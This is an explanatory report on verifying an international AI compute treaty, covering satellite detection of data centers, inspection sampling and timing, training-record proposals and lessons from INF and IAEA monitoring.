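An error of 6% would be small enough for their purpose. In their example, a slowdown cuts the total share of compute that goes to capabilities from 66% to 20%, far too large a change for such an error to hide. The same error would be much less adequate for enforcing a cap on training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the error is a share of total compute, 6% of that is about 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month. To enforce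 a cap, auditors would need the underlying log as well as the published percentages. A run of that size takes about 70 million H100-hours and would be hard to overlook in the log if the company recorded it as one job.

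## How small a data center can remote sensing find?

Analysts with satellite images can probably find most data centers that draw 10 megawatts or more, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, as long as nobody is trying to hide them. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and a site with about 100 H100s has no visible outside features that distinguish it. The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin, though, and a state might be able to hide a much larger site.

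### What shows from outside

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a large group of chips needs a lot of cooling equipment, much of which usually sits outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators beside the building, and a substation that connects the site to the power grid.

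According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, analysts need images at 50 centimeters per pixel or finer to identify such features, and finer than 30 centimeters to make out the small fans on some chillers. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. The features also vary by country and company. Substations in the United Arab Emirates and China are often indoors, and Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, although it can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips.

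Cooling equipment also gives a rough idea of a site's size. Epoch AI uses the formula:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is what the computers themselves use, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site gave almost the same figure. Other estimates are less exact, and Epoch AI expects about 80% of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true IT power. For a site with 100,000 H100s, that means a range of about 71,000 to 140,000, even if analysts know the type of chip. Analysts would notice if a state declared only a third of its chips, but not if it left out a tenth. Misidentifying the equipment causes bigger errors. Epoch AI once mistook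 air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, an implausible amount for the building.

Construction is easier to see than equipment. The free, frequent images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are too coarse to show a fan but can show cleared land and new roofs. A large data center opens in stages over months or years, so analysts may have plenty of warning before the chips arrive. That partly makes up for the short breakout times at large sites.

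Infrared images can show whether a finished building is in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips and cooling run constantly. In electricity records, a data center's load is similarly steady and high, while most commercial buildings use much more power at some hours than at others. Analysts need the utility's cooperation to see those records, but they can photograph a site without asking anyone.

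None of this reveals whether a data center contains AI chips. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) explains that AI clusters and general-purpose clusters use similar buildings and servers, so they can be hard to tell apart without knowing what hardware is inside. In late 2024, Pilz and Heim argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because they don't show the number or type of chips. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that point but considers the images valuable for checking construction and roughly estimating capacity. Its case studies of a data center in Ajman, in the UAE, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis found inconsistencies between what companies had announced and what the images showed.

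### From 100,000 H100s down to 100

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how these signatures weaken as a facility shrinks. They assume that an H100 needs about one kilowatt, including its share of the server.

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 100 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists studied campuses of this scale, which often cover tens or hundreds of football fields. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding such a site would be difficult, but they don't rule it out.

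A data center with 10,000 AI chips draws 10 megawatts and could fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters, less than a third of a soccer field. It still needs large water-cooled chillers or a tall array of cooling towers on the ground, which would look odd next to such a small building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. The site's electricity use stands out less, because aluminum smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power around the clock. The US government has identified 137 such mines with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts.

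Cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts, so a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would probably use air-cooled chillers. These are long boxes on the roof or a concrete pad, and hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices have them too. A steady load of one megawatt is also normal for a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse.

A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter shipping container. The outdoor part of the cooling system looks like ordinary air conditioning, and 43% of American commercial buildings have similar equipment. The container would draw about 100 kilowatts, no more than many medium-sized businesses. Drones and aircraft can take much sharper pictures than satellites, but that doesn't help when there is no distinctive feature to photograph.

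How much these limits matter depends on the treaty's cap on training compute. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the sites analysts can't see are fairly harmless individually, since even 10,000 H100-equivalents would need most of a year to reach it. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach it in a month. MIRI's threshold for declaring a cluster is 16 H100s, less than 1/600 the size of the smallest site analysts can reliably find.

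The amount of compute that a site can hold without being detected will also grow, because analysts detect buildings, cooling and power rather than compute itself. If compute per megawatt keeps growing by 40% a year, a 10-megawatt site will hold about twice as much compute in two years as it does now.

### Clymer's classifier

Most of the evidence for the 10-megawatt limit comes from a data center classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten use it to estimate what satellite surveillance can detect. The classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed four smaller ones, with capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

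Those four were the only sites below 10 megawatts in the sample, so the classifier was not tested between 3.2 and 10 megawatts and could start to fail anywhere in that range. Four misses are also too few to prove that it can't find small sites. A classifier that finds half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time.

A perfect score on large sites is hard to interpret without knowing how many there were, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number. If there were ten, a classifier that finds only 74% of large sites would have a 5% chance of finding them all. If there were 50, a classifier that finds 94% would have the same chance. They also don't report how often the classifier mistook something else for a data center, which matters just as much when analysts search a whole country.

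Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 figure rests on this one analysis. They think it shows that detection is possible at that size, but that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public ones. The sample also included sites whose locations were already known, which may be easier to spot than other sites.

### Epoch AI's catalog

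Epoch AI's catalog of AI data centers better shows what a sustained search can achieve. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the catalog launched in November 2025 with 13 large American sites that had about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or 15% of the roughly 15 million delivered by then. By September 2026, it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The estimate for December 3, 2026, is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

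At the central estimate, more than 20 million H100-equivalents have no publicly known location. Most of them are probably not hidden, since Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It warns that many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Data centers* lists 99 sites with a total capacity of 20.4 gigawatts. Their average capacity is about 206 megawatts, roughly 20 times the size at which detection is supposed to become difficult.

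The catalog is also a poor measure of what analysts can find from satellite images alone, because most searches begin with a news report, a company announcement or a database entry. For example, analysts read in the *New York Times* that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, found some likely buildings, and compared them with a known Amazon site in Indiana. Analysts sometimes find sites by accident, as when they were looking for a Meta data center in Ohio and came across new Amazon and Microsoft ones. But a government hiding a data center would not announce which county it was in, and many governments don't publish building permits either.

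### Too many ordinary buildings

A verifying body searching for undeclared sites would have to examine a very large number of lawful ones. Pilz and Heim estimated in July 2023 that the world had 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, including 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 110 to 225 above 100. These are 70% confidence intervals, and the count above 10 megawatts is probably too low, because public data omits many corporate and Chinese sites. The numbers have presumably grown since then. A commercial database described by Bordelon (2026) listed more than 13,000 data centers in early 2026. That is within the 2023 range, but the database may use a different minimum size.

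Suppose that each size range contains one hidden AI site, and that a screening test always detects it but also wrongly flags 2% of lawful data centers.

| Size searched for | Lawful data centers (2023) | False leads | Share of leads that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 MW | 110–225 | 2–5 | 18–31% |
| Above 10 MW | 335–1,325 | 7–27 | 4–13% |
| Above 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 | 200–600 | 0.2–0.5% |

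A body with a few dozen inspectors could follow up every lead in the first two rows. For the last row, it would have to visit hundreds of innocent businesses to find one violation. A real test would do worse, because it would miss some hidden sites and probably make more mistakes with small buildings.

The table also leaves out everything that isn't a data center. The United States alone has millions of medium-sized businesses with a steady load of around 100 kilowatts, and a 2% error rate would produce 20,000 false leads per million. Cooling towers reveal a 10-megawatt site, but other buildings have them too. If 3% of smaller commercial buildings have one, that is 30,000 per million, although few would have a large array on the ground. Electricity records could shorten the list, but a cold-storage warehouse has both chillers and a flat load, so it might look like a data center in both remote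 sensing and electricity records.

A treaty could reduce false leads by having states list all their data centers above a certain size, whether or not they contain AI chips. Analysts could then concentrate on buildings missing from the list. The survey that the US Energy Information Administration proposed in November would produce a similar list for American sites of 1 megawatt or more. Such a list wouldn't help analysts find AI chips inside a data center that the state had listed as an ordinary one, because they would be looking for unlisted buildings.

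### Obscure or hidden

Many data centers are obscure because nobody has written about them or because they occupy part of an older building. More searching will gradually find them. Epoch AI's coverage roughly tripled in a year. Analysts can also learn from their mistakes, since owners of ordinary data centers don't change the design to avoid detection.

A state hiding a data center will try to evade detection. It can read the published detection methods and try to remove the features analysts look for, so a high detection rate on ordinary data centers is weak evidence that a concealed one would be found. The state can also close its airspace to drones and aircraft. If it generates power on site, there may be no utility records to examine, and the on-site generation wouldn't look suspicious because lawful data centers increasingly use it too.

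Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a state might be able to hide even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The smallest site that analysts can confidently rule out is therefore about ten times larger when a state is trying to conceal it. They call the subject under-investigated and say their range is highly uncertain. This matters for a limit of 10^26 FLOP, because a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need only 29 days to reach it.

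Concealment has to work from the first day of construction, however, because analysts who receive a tip years later can go back through archived images to see when somebody cleared the land and what arrived afterwards. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising for concealed sites because a data center has to release its heat. For underground sites, seismic sensors can pick up vibration from cooling equipment. These sensors have to be close to the suspected site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country.

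### Whistleblowers and other intelligence

A person who has worked in a hidden data center knows what it is, even if the building looks ordinary. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that whistleblower programs could work even if a developer split its work among relatively small clusters, which satellites are little help in finding.

Size still matters, because smaller sites employ fewer people who could report them. Suppose each person who knows about a site has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is 63% if 100 people know and about 10% if ten know. The 1% could be far too high under a government that punishes informers severely. The people who know may also all be loyal for the same reasons, in which case adding more of them would raise the chance of a report by less than this calculation implies.

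Suppliers are another source of information. Data centers need many specialized components besides chips, including cooling and power equipment, and the companies that sell them keep customer records. Customs data can show where the equipment went. These records would be especially useful for tracing the roughly one-fifth of 2025's compute that has no publicly known owner, since they could help analysts choose a region to photograph.

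Intercepted communications are less promising. Nearly all the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building, passing between chips. External traffic, such as downloads of data and software, is modest and intermittent, and a careful operator could eliminate it. Any of these sources might still provide enough evidence to justify a challenge inspection.

### Treaty protection for satellites

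Arms control treaties have often protected this kind of surveillance. The database that Andersson Sundén and colleagues analyzed contains ten clauses that forbid states from interfering with each other's national technical means, and seven that prohibit concealment. All 17 are in bilateral treaties, such as the American–Soviet agreements SALT I and START, so a multilateral AI treaty with similar protections would be new.

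The United States and China could largely copy the old clauses, since each has satellites and wants to watch the other. A country on a lower tier might have no satellites of its own, so it would get less in return for promising not to hide its buildings. It could gain more if the verifying body bought commercial images and shared them with every member. The IAEA routinely uses satellite images to evaluate what states report and to plan inspections, and Epoch AI's work shows that even a private research group can order new images of a particular site.

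A ban on concealment, like a duty to declare, would make hiding a data center a violation in itself. It would be hard to draft because operators have lawful reasons to put equipment out of sight, such as housing a substation indoors to protect it from desert heat or enclosing transformers to reduce noise. A treaty could let operators cover anything, as long as they declare what is underneath.

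## What do periodic inspections add?

An inspector inside a data center can read serial numbers, open servers and question staff, none of which is possible from a satellite. Periodic inspections are therefore a good way to catch a state that has sold or moved its declared chips. They are much worse at catching a prohibited training run, because a run can start and finish between two visits. Tamper-proof records of what the chips have done would largely solve that problem, but the technology is still at the research stage.

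### Inside a declared data center

The most detailed procedure comes from work on American export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how US officials or accredited auditors could confirm that exported chips are still where the buyer said they would be. An international inspector checking chips against a state's register would have much the same task.

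Before an inspection, the operator sends an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping and receiving logs, and the names and credentials of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. On site, the inspectors choose a random sample of chips, compare their serial numbers with the inventory, and take photographs stamped with the time and location. They then report any discrepancies and the operator's explanations. These checks depend on a reliable inventory, although an inspector without one could still notice that a building is far too small for the chips it supposedly holds.

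A matching serial number doesn't prove that the real chip is present. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already left when inspectors came, and that the conspirators had replaced them with non-working replicas bearing manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the visit. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone they meet, test whether the equipment works, and examine the labels for tampering. A stronger test is to switch a chip on and have it prove its identity with a built-in cryptographic key. This takes longer, so inspectors might do it only for some of the chips whose serial numbers they have read.

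Wasil and colleagues also propose that inspectors review training records and interview key staff. Regular interviews could give a potential whistleblower a chance to talk even if the employer blocks other contact with the verifying body.

Inspectors can leave seals and cameras behind to cover the time between visits. The IAEA uses passive seals, such as a uniquely marked loop of wire that has to be broken to open a container, and active seals, which electronically log every opening and closing. Seals would work well on a storeroom of uninstalled chips, but technicians in a working data center would have to break them fairly often to replace chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace 45 a year, or nearly one a week. Each broken seal would be a small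 anomaly for inspectors to resolve, probably by checking the camera footage and recounting that rack.

### Inspecting by video

Live video saves the cost of travel. Inspectors can watch through fixed cameras or direct a staff member carrying a camera through the building. However, the operator could use AI to generate a fake feed of a compliant facility. To make this harder, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors make unpredictable requests, such as asking staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack. Each fixed camera should be in view of another camera and carry a cryptographic certificate that identifies the device.

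Avellar and Grunewald rate physical inspections as highly effective. They rate both kinds of video inspection as moderately effective, meaning that a sophisticated actor could evade them. These ratings are based on their judgment, not on tests. Video looks weakest for the top tier of a graded system, since the states with the most compute are also likely to be the best at faking footage.

They give a high rating to a cheaper method that nobody yet uses for this purpose. An official would pick a serial number at random, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby embassy or similar office. The short deadline makes it difficult to retrieve a chip from another country in time. Under a treaty, the verifying body could run regional offices to receive the chips. The method would help to check a register, but inspectors would learn little about the work a chip had been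 doing before it was shipped.

### How many chips to check

Suppose a fraction f of the declared chips are missing, fake or misused, and that checking any one of them would reveal the problem. A randomly chosen chip is fine with probability 1 − f. At a large site, n random checks all land on good chips with probability (1 − f)^n, so the chance of finding at least one bad chip is:

detection probability = 1 − (1 − f)^n

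If 10% of the chips are bad, 22 checks give a 90% chance of finding at least one. If 1% are bad, reaching the same chance takes about 230 checks.

| Share of chips missing or misused | Checks for 50% | Checks for 90% | Checks for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

The total number of chips doesn't appear in the formula, so 230 checks are as likely to reveal that 1% are missing from a stock of five million as from one of 50,000. But 1% of five million is 50,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months. If inspectors want to detect a fixed number of missing chips, they have to check more chips in states that have larger stocks. Detecting 1,000 dummies among 100,000 chips took about 230 checks in the earlier example, but detecting 1,000 among a million would take about 2,300.

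The formula also assumes that every check works. If a check reveals a bad chip only with probability d, f becomes f × d, so a 50% success rate roughly doubles the number of checks needed. This adjustment assumes that each check has an independent chance of success. If the replicas fool the inspectors' test every time, more checks will not help.

### When to visit

A missing chip is still missing when the inspectors arrive, but a training run may be over. Suppose that visits come at random, at an average rate of r a year, and that a prohibited run lasts T years. Divide the run into m short intervals, each with a chance rT/m of containing a visit. The chance of no visit during the whole run is (1 − rT/m)^m, which approaches e^(−rT) as the intervals get shorter. The chance of at least one visit during the run is therefore:

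detection probability = 1 − e^(−rT)

For a three-month run, T is 0.25. Two visits a year give a 39% chance of catching it, and twelve give 95%. Shorter runs are much harder to catch:

| Average visits a year | Three-month run | 29-day run | Three-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 15% | 2% |
| 4 | 63% | 27% | 3% |
| 12 | 95% | 61% | 9% |
| 52 | Nearly 100% | 98% | 35% |

The last two columns match the breakout times for a run of 10^26 FLOP with 100,000 and a million H100-equivalents. Monthly visits would be a reasonable deterrent to a state with 100,000, but even weekly visits would usually miss a run by a state with a million.

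These figures apply only if the operator can't predict the visits. If inspectors always came on January 1 and July 1, an operator could start a three-month run on January 2 with no risk of a visit. Fixed monthly visits would leave no gap that long, but the operator could save the partly trained model the evening before each visit, run something lawful for a day, and then resume training, finishing a few days late.

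Advance notice causes the same problem. The IAEA's standard agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice for some routine inspections and a week for the rest. NPEC, which quotes the agreement, says such visits are hardly surprising. An operator could stop a training run well within 24 hours.

The IAEA has experimented with shorter notice. Sanborn and Lu, in *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection*, describe trials at three nuclear fuel factories. Inspectors gave two hours' notice at an American plant, and at a Swedish one they could reach the production area within 30 minutes. In 1983, a group of governments and inspectorates agreed on unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls of uranium enrichment plants, on average 4 to 12 times a year. The rate would depend partly on how long the operator needed to rearrange the machines to make weapons material. A compute treaty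 could also base the frequency of visits on breakout time.

A second American trial, in 1993, added a "mailbox". The plant declared the contents of each item to the IAEA and to a tamper-evident computer on site before it knew whether inspectors were coming. It then had to keep the item available for a set period. Inspectors made eight random visits in about six months. The trial largely succeeded, though a few items passed through the plant too quickly to be checked. A data center could likewise declare every large job as it starts. Inspectors who arrived two hours later could then compare the declared jobs with what the chips were doing.

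An annual quota of visits would undermine random timing. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), a mathematical study of inspectors with limited resources, finds that if the inspector can commit to a random strategy, the inspected party will obey the rules as long as the inspector has visits left. Under a quota of two visits a year, an operator who had received both by May could start a prohibited run in June with no risk of another visit that year. Fixing only the average rate would be better, because a visit in May would then leave the chance of one in June unchanged.

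### Records that outlast the run

Inspectors don't have to arrive during a run if they can find evidence of it afterwards. If records survive for L years after the run, the window in which a visit would catch it grows from T to T + L:

detection probability = 1 − e^(−r(T + L))

With two random visits a year, inspectors have a 2% chance of detecting a three-day run without records, and an 87% chance if records are kept for a year. If records are kept for longer than the gap between visits, even visits on fixed dates will catch the run. Both results require that the operator can't change or delete the records. Detection may also come too late, because with two random visits a year, inspectors would arrive on average six months after the run ended, and someone could have copied the model by then.

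*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) introduced this use of stored training records. In its design, a chip's firmware, its built-in control software, interrupts the chip at random moments and copies the part of the model in its memory to the operator's storage. It also saves a *hash*, a short fingerprint that in practice only that exact data could produce. The random timing stops the operator from swapping in a harmless model just before a copy. The operator must also keep a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors later sample chips at random, look for tampering, read the hashes, and ask for a transcript that accounts for each one. An operator concerned about security could send the sampled chips to a neutral site rather than let inspectors in.

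Shavit's calculation combines the sampling and timing rules. Inspectors can detect a run from a sampled chip only if the chip took part and saved a hash during the period they are checking. If chips save a hash every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips in the run will have at least one from any 30-day period. If an operator with 100,000 H100s uses 314 of them for a year to complete a run of about 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would need to check 771 chips over the year for a 90% chance of catching it. The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the legal limit, because a hash saved before the run passed the limit doesn't show a violation.

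Shavit estimated that inspectors would need to check 232,000 chips a year to catch a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, assuming a world stock equivalent to about 30 million H100s. He thought 232 inspectors could do this, fewer than the IAEA had in 2021. For today's stock of roughly 44 million H100-equivalents, the same method gives about 340,000 checks a year. Lowering the limit to 10^24 FLOP, as MIRI proposes, would raise that to 3.4 million.

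Shavit presented the design as a set of open problems, and several remain unsolved. Firmware can't easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, so some chips would need exemptions. Many older chips also lack the necessary security features. In April 2026, Ansari still counted proof of training among the least mature of 20 hardware mechanisms.

Researchers have kept the basic idea but changed where the records come from or how inspectors check them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, chips sign certificates of their work, and the operator must produce enough certificates to account for all its computing time. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes making the records outside the chips. The verifier hashes and timestamps all data entering or leaving the data center, and the operator must later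 show that its declared jobs match this traffic.

Checking a transcript is also difficult because repeating a training run on modern hardware rarely gives exactly the same numbers. *OVIG* (2026) therefore compares the updates made to the model during training and allows for small, innocent differences. *Training Witnesses* (2026) checks that each recorded update follows from the last one under an algorithm the developer declared in advance.

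### Random searches for undeclared sites

According to Avellar and Grunewald, the IAEA missed Iraq's secret nuclear program before 1991 partly because it mostly inspected declared facilities. Inspectors looking for hidden chips could also visit ordinary businesses at random. Parshall's *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) calculates how many visits this would take in the United States.

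In his scenario, a developer splits a training run among groups of 16 H100s, each small enough to be exempt from MIRI's declaration rule. With cooling, each group draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 households do. A group with its own electricity meter would stand out because it runs day and night, so the developer hides each one behind the meter of a business that uses at least five times as much power as the group. About 235,000 American sites are large enough.

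If S of N possible hosts have a hidden group, and inspectors visit k different hosts at random, each group escapes with probability 1 − dk/N, where d is the chance that a visit to the right host succeeds. All S groups escape with probability (1 − dk/N)^S. Parshall uses this to find the number of visits needed for a 95% chance of discovering at least one group within two years:

| Training run (FLOP) | Hidden groups of 16 | Visits a year if every visit succeeds | Visits a year if half do |
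|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,112 | 48,224 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,649 | 5,297 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 267 | 534 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more hosts, and finding one group is enough to expose the run. A run of 10^24 FLOP would need only two groups, so by the same formula inspectors would have to make about 91,000 visits a year. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. Random searches are therefore practical for enforcing high training limits, but not for one as low as MIRI's.

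The figures are optimistic in some ways. They assume that electricity data exposes every group hidden behind a smaller business, but with the simple screening test that Parshall tried, the number of visits roughly doubles. He also notes that a group hidden well enough to survive one visit would probably survive the next, so repeat visits help less than the formula implies. Most importantly, the calculation assumes that the electricity data is trustworthy. That is reasonable when a government is looking for a private company, but a government hiding its own chips could falsify the data.

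### Challenge inspections

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would let any member request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, subject to a majority vote of the council. The state would then have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the inspected state and the requesting state would have to approve the team, so the agency would keep lists of acceptable inspectors. A state could receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the council changed that limit by majority vote.

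Twenty-four hours is too little time for a state to secretly empty a large building. A site with 10,000 chips has about 1,250 eight-chip servers, and trucks would have to carry them past the people watching the gate. But a state could easily stop a training run and erase ordinary computer files in that time. A suspected state with a seat on the council would also hear about the request before the 24 hours began.

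The cap of 20 inspections is generous for sites above 10 megawatts, since the earlier screening example produced at most 27 false leads of that size worldwide. It produced hundreds of false leads for smaller sites, and a country with many of them would soon use up its inspections.

A bigger concern is that states might never ask for an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since it took effect in 1997, but no member appears ever to have requested one. A requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it within 12 hours, so the voting rule doesn't explain the lack of requests. The MIRI draft requires a majority in favor, so its inspections would be harder to start.

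A more likely explanation is that making an accusation is risky. A government that requests an inspection may have to reveal how it learned about the site. It will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing, and the accused state may demand an inspection in return. The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations, but it is probably a weak deterrent because nobody has carried it out in almost thirty years.

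Routine inspections avoid this problem. The New START nuclear treaty allowed the United States and Russia to each conduct up to 18 inspections a year without alleging a violation. A compute treaty could likewise have inspectors choose some undeclared buildings at random, perhaps from a list of large electricity users, so that a visit would not imply an accusation.

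## What do resident inspectors add?

Resident inspectors can notice within hours that someone has moved chips, rewired a hall or switched on a machine that should be off, while periodic inspectors might take months. But residents can't see what a computer is calculating, so a state's claims about its workloads stay largely untested. States could still station inspectors on site before better tools exist, if they are willing to switch off the chips whose use nobody can verify.

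### Votkinsk and Magna

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which the Soviet Union was still assembling at a plant in Votkinsk. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the official American history of the treaty's inspections, the two missiles had similar first stages, canisters and railcars, so an SS-20 could have left the plant disguised as an SS-25. One reliable difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 meters on the SS-20 and 3.07 meters on the SS-25, but the canister hid it from view.

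Each side could station up to 30 inspectors at one plant, around the clock, for up to 13 years. The first American inspectors reached Votkinsk on July 2, 1988. Soviet inspectors arrived the same day in Magna, Utah, at a plant that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. The United States made no lookalike missile there but offered the site for reciprocity. Monitoring ended at midnight on May 31, 2001, according to the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*.

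Neither team could enter the plant it was watching. According to *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, the Americans worked from a compound 50 yards from the main exit and patrolled the 4.7-kilometer perimeter. They could weigh and measure every vehicle leaving the plant, and they ignored any that were too small or too light to hold an SS-20 or its longest stage. The Soviets had to state in advance whether a larger shipment contained a missile. The inspectors could measure and X-ray the canister and, eight times a year, have one opened.

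The treaty also restricted the site to make it easier to monitor. The plant could have only two exits besides the main gate, both with sensors, and aircraft could land inside the perimeter only in an emergency. Without these limits, thirty people working in shifts could hardly have covered a plant of that size.

The worst dispute was over CargoScan, the American X-ray machine. American experts declared it ready in January 1990, but Soviet officials objected to the storage of its data on magnetic tape, the operating procedures and the safety of the X-rays. On March 1 a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant, and the Soviets refused to let the Americans scan it. The car sat in the American compound under constant watch for more than a week, until Soviet officials said they were taking it away. The inspectors had its canister opened, but two more missile cars left that day without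 a scan. The American secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister, experts from both countries spent five days at the plant, and CargoScan was working by the end of the month.

The inspectors had therefore spent nearly 21 months without the instrument that Washington considered essential. During that time they relied on measuring tapes, patrols and opened canisters, which gave them weaker assurance. A compute treaty could easily go through a similar period while governments argue about network sensors.

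Day-to-day relations were better. After the first year, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that neither side had caught an inspector doing anything illegal, although the American hosts were somewhat uncomfortable having Soviet inspectors there. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure of the INF verification system. That system also included satellites and short visits to other sites, so we can't tell from its record how much the resident inspectors contributed.

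### Inside reprocessing plants

IAEA inspectors work on site, and their longest continuous presence has been at reprocessing plants, which dissolve used reactor fuel and separate the plutonium. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes three of these plants. At the Karlsruhe plant in Germany, which produced about 300 kg of plutonium a year and closed in 1990, inspectors were on duty or on call at all hours. At the Tokai plant in Japan, one inspector was on duty for each of the three daily shifts whenever the plant was running.

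The Karlsruhe plant was small and old, which made it easier to monitor. Pens recorded the state of the process on paper charts that an inspector could understand at a glance, and the inspectors learned the plant well enough to tell a routine job from an unusual one. They copied readings from 25 tanks and used them to check the operator's account of events. To falsify the charts, the operator would have had to make many of them agree by hand. Newer plants keep this information in databases that inspectors have to search. A data center is even harder to monitor, because a program could generate thousands of false logs that agree with one another.

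Learning what is normal also takes time. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency says its monitors at Votkinsk typically served for 3, 6 or 18 weeks. Three weeks may be enough for a monitor who measures railcars, but it is probably too short to learn how a large data center normally runs.

The third plant, Rokkasho in Japan, is larger, with more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras. Its designers planned for 800 tonnes of fuel a year. At Karlsruhe's ratio of plutonium to fuel, that would yield about 8,000 kg of plutonium, or a thousand significant quantities, so a measurement error of 1% would equal ten significant quantities. Ehinger and Johnson write that the IAEA always knew its measurements could not reliably detect the loss of one. The agency therefore added checks on whether the plant was operating as declared, including random samples and short-notice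 visits to particular points in the process. Even with all that equipment, Ehinger and Johnson consider the observations of well-trained inspectors the most valuable resource at the plant.

### A team at a data center

A compute treaty could put resident inspectors at the gate, as at Votkinsk, or inside the building, as at Tokai. A team at the gate would mainly track chips entering and leaving. An eight-chip server weighs over 100 kg, but a single chip fits in a backpack, so the inspectors would have to search bags as well as trucks. The treaty could limit the number of exits, as the INF Treaty did.

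A team inside could also check cables, seals and switched-off machines. This table gives rough, illustrative detection times for a site with 100,000 chips:

| Change | Two random visits a year | Residents inside |
|---|---|---|
| Servers arrive or leave | Six months on average | Minutes to hours |
| Someone breaks a seal | Six months on average | Hours, on the next round |
| The operator rewires 1% of the servers | Six months on average | About one shift |
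| Machines that should be off start running | Possibly never, if they are off again by the next visit | Minutes to hours |
| Declared chips carry out a prohibited run | Only with reliable records | Only with reliable records |

The rewiring estimate assumes that the site has 12,500 servers and that a pair of inspectors needs two minutes to compare one server's cables with the declared plan. Checking every server would take the pair more than 17 days of nonstop work. But they could check 230 randomly chosen servers in less than eight hours, which by the earlier sampling formula would give them a 90% chance of finding a change that affects 1% of the servers.

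Resident inspectors would be little help in finding undeclared sites. At Votkinsk, inspectors could travel up to 50 kilometers from the plant, but only for leisure, with permission and usually with an escort. A host government would probably insist on similar limits around a data center.

### What inspectors can't see

The American inspectors at Votkinsk looked for an object of known length. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which is harder than checking for a banned substance. The output of a training run is also physically small. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

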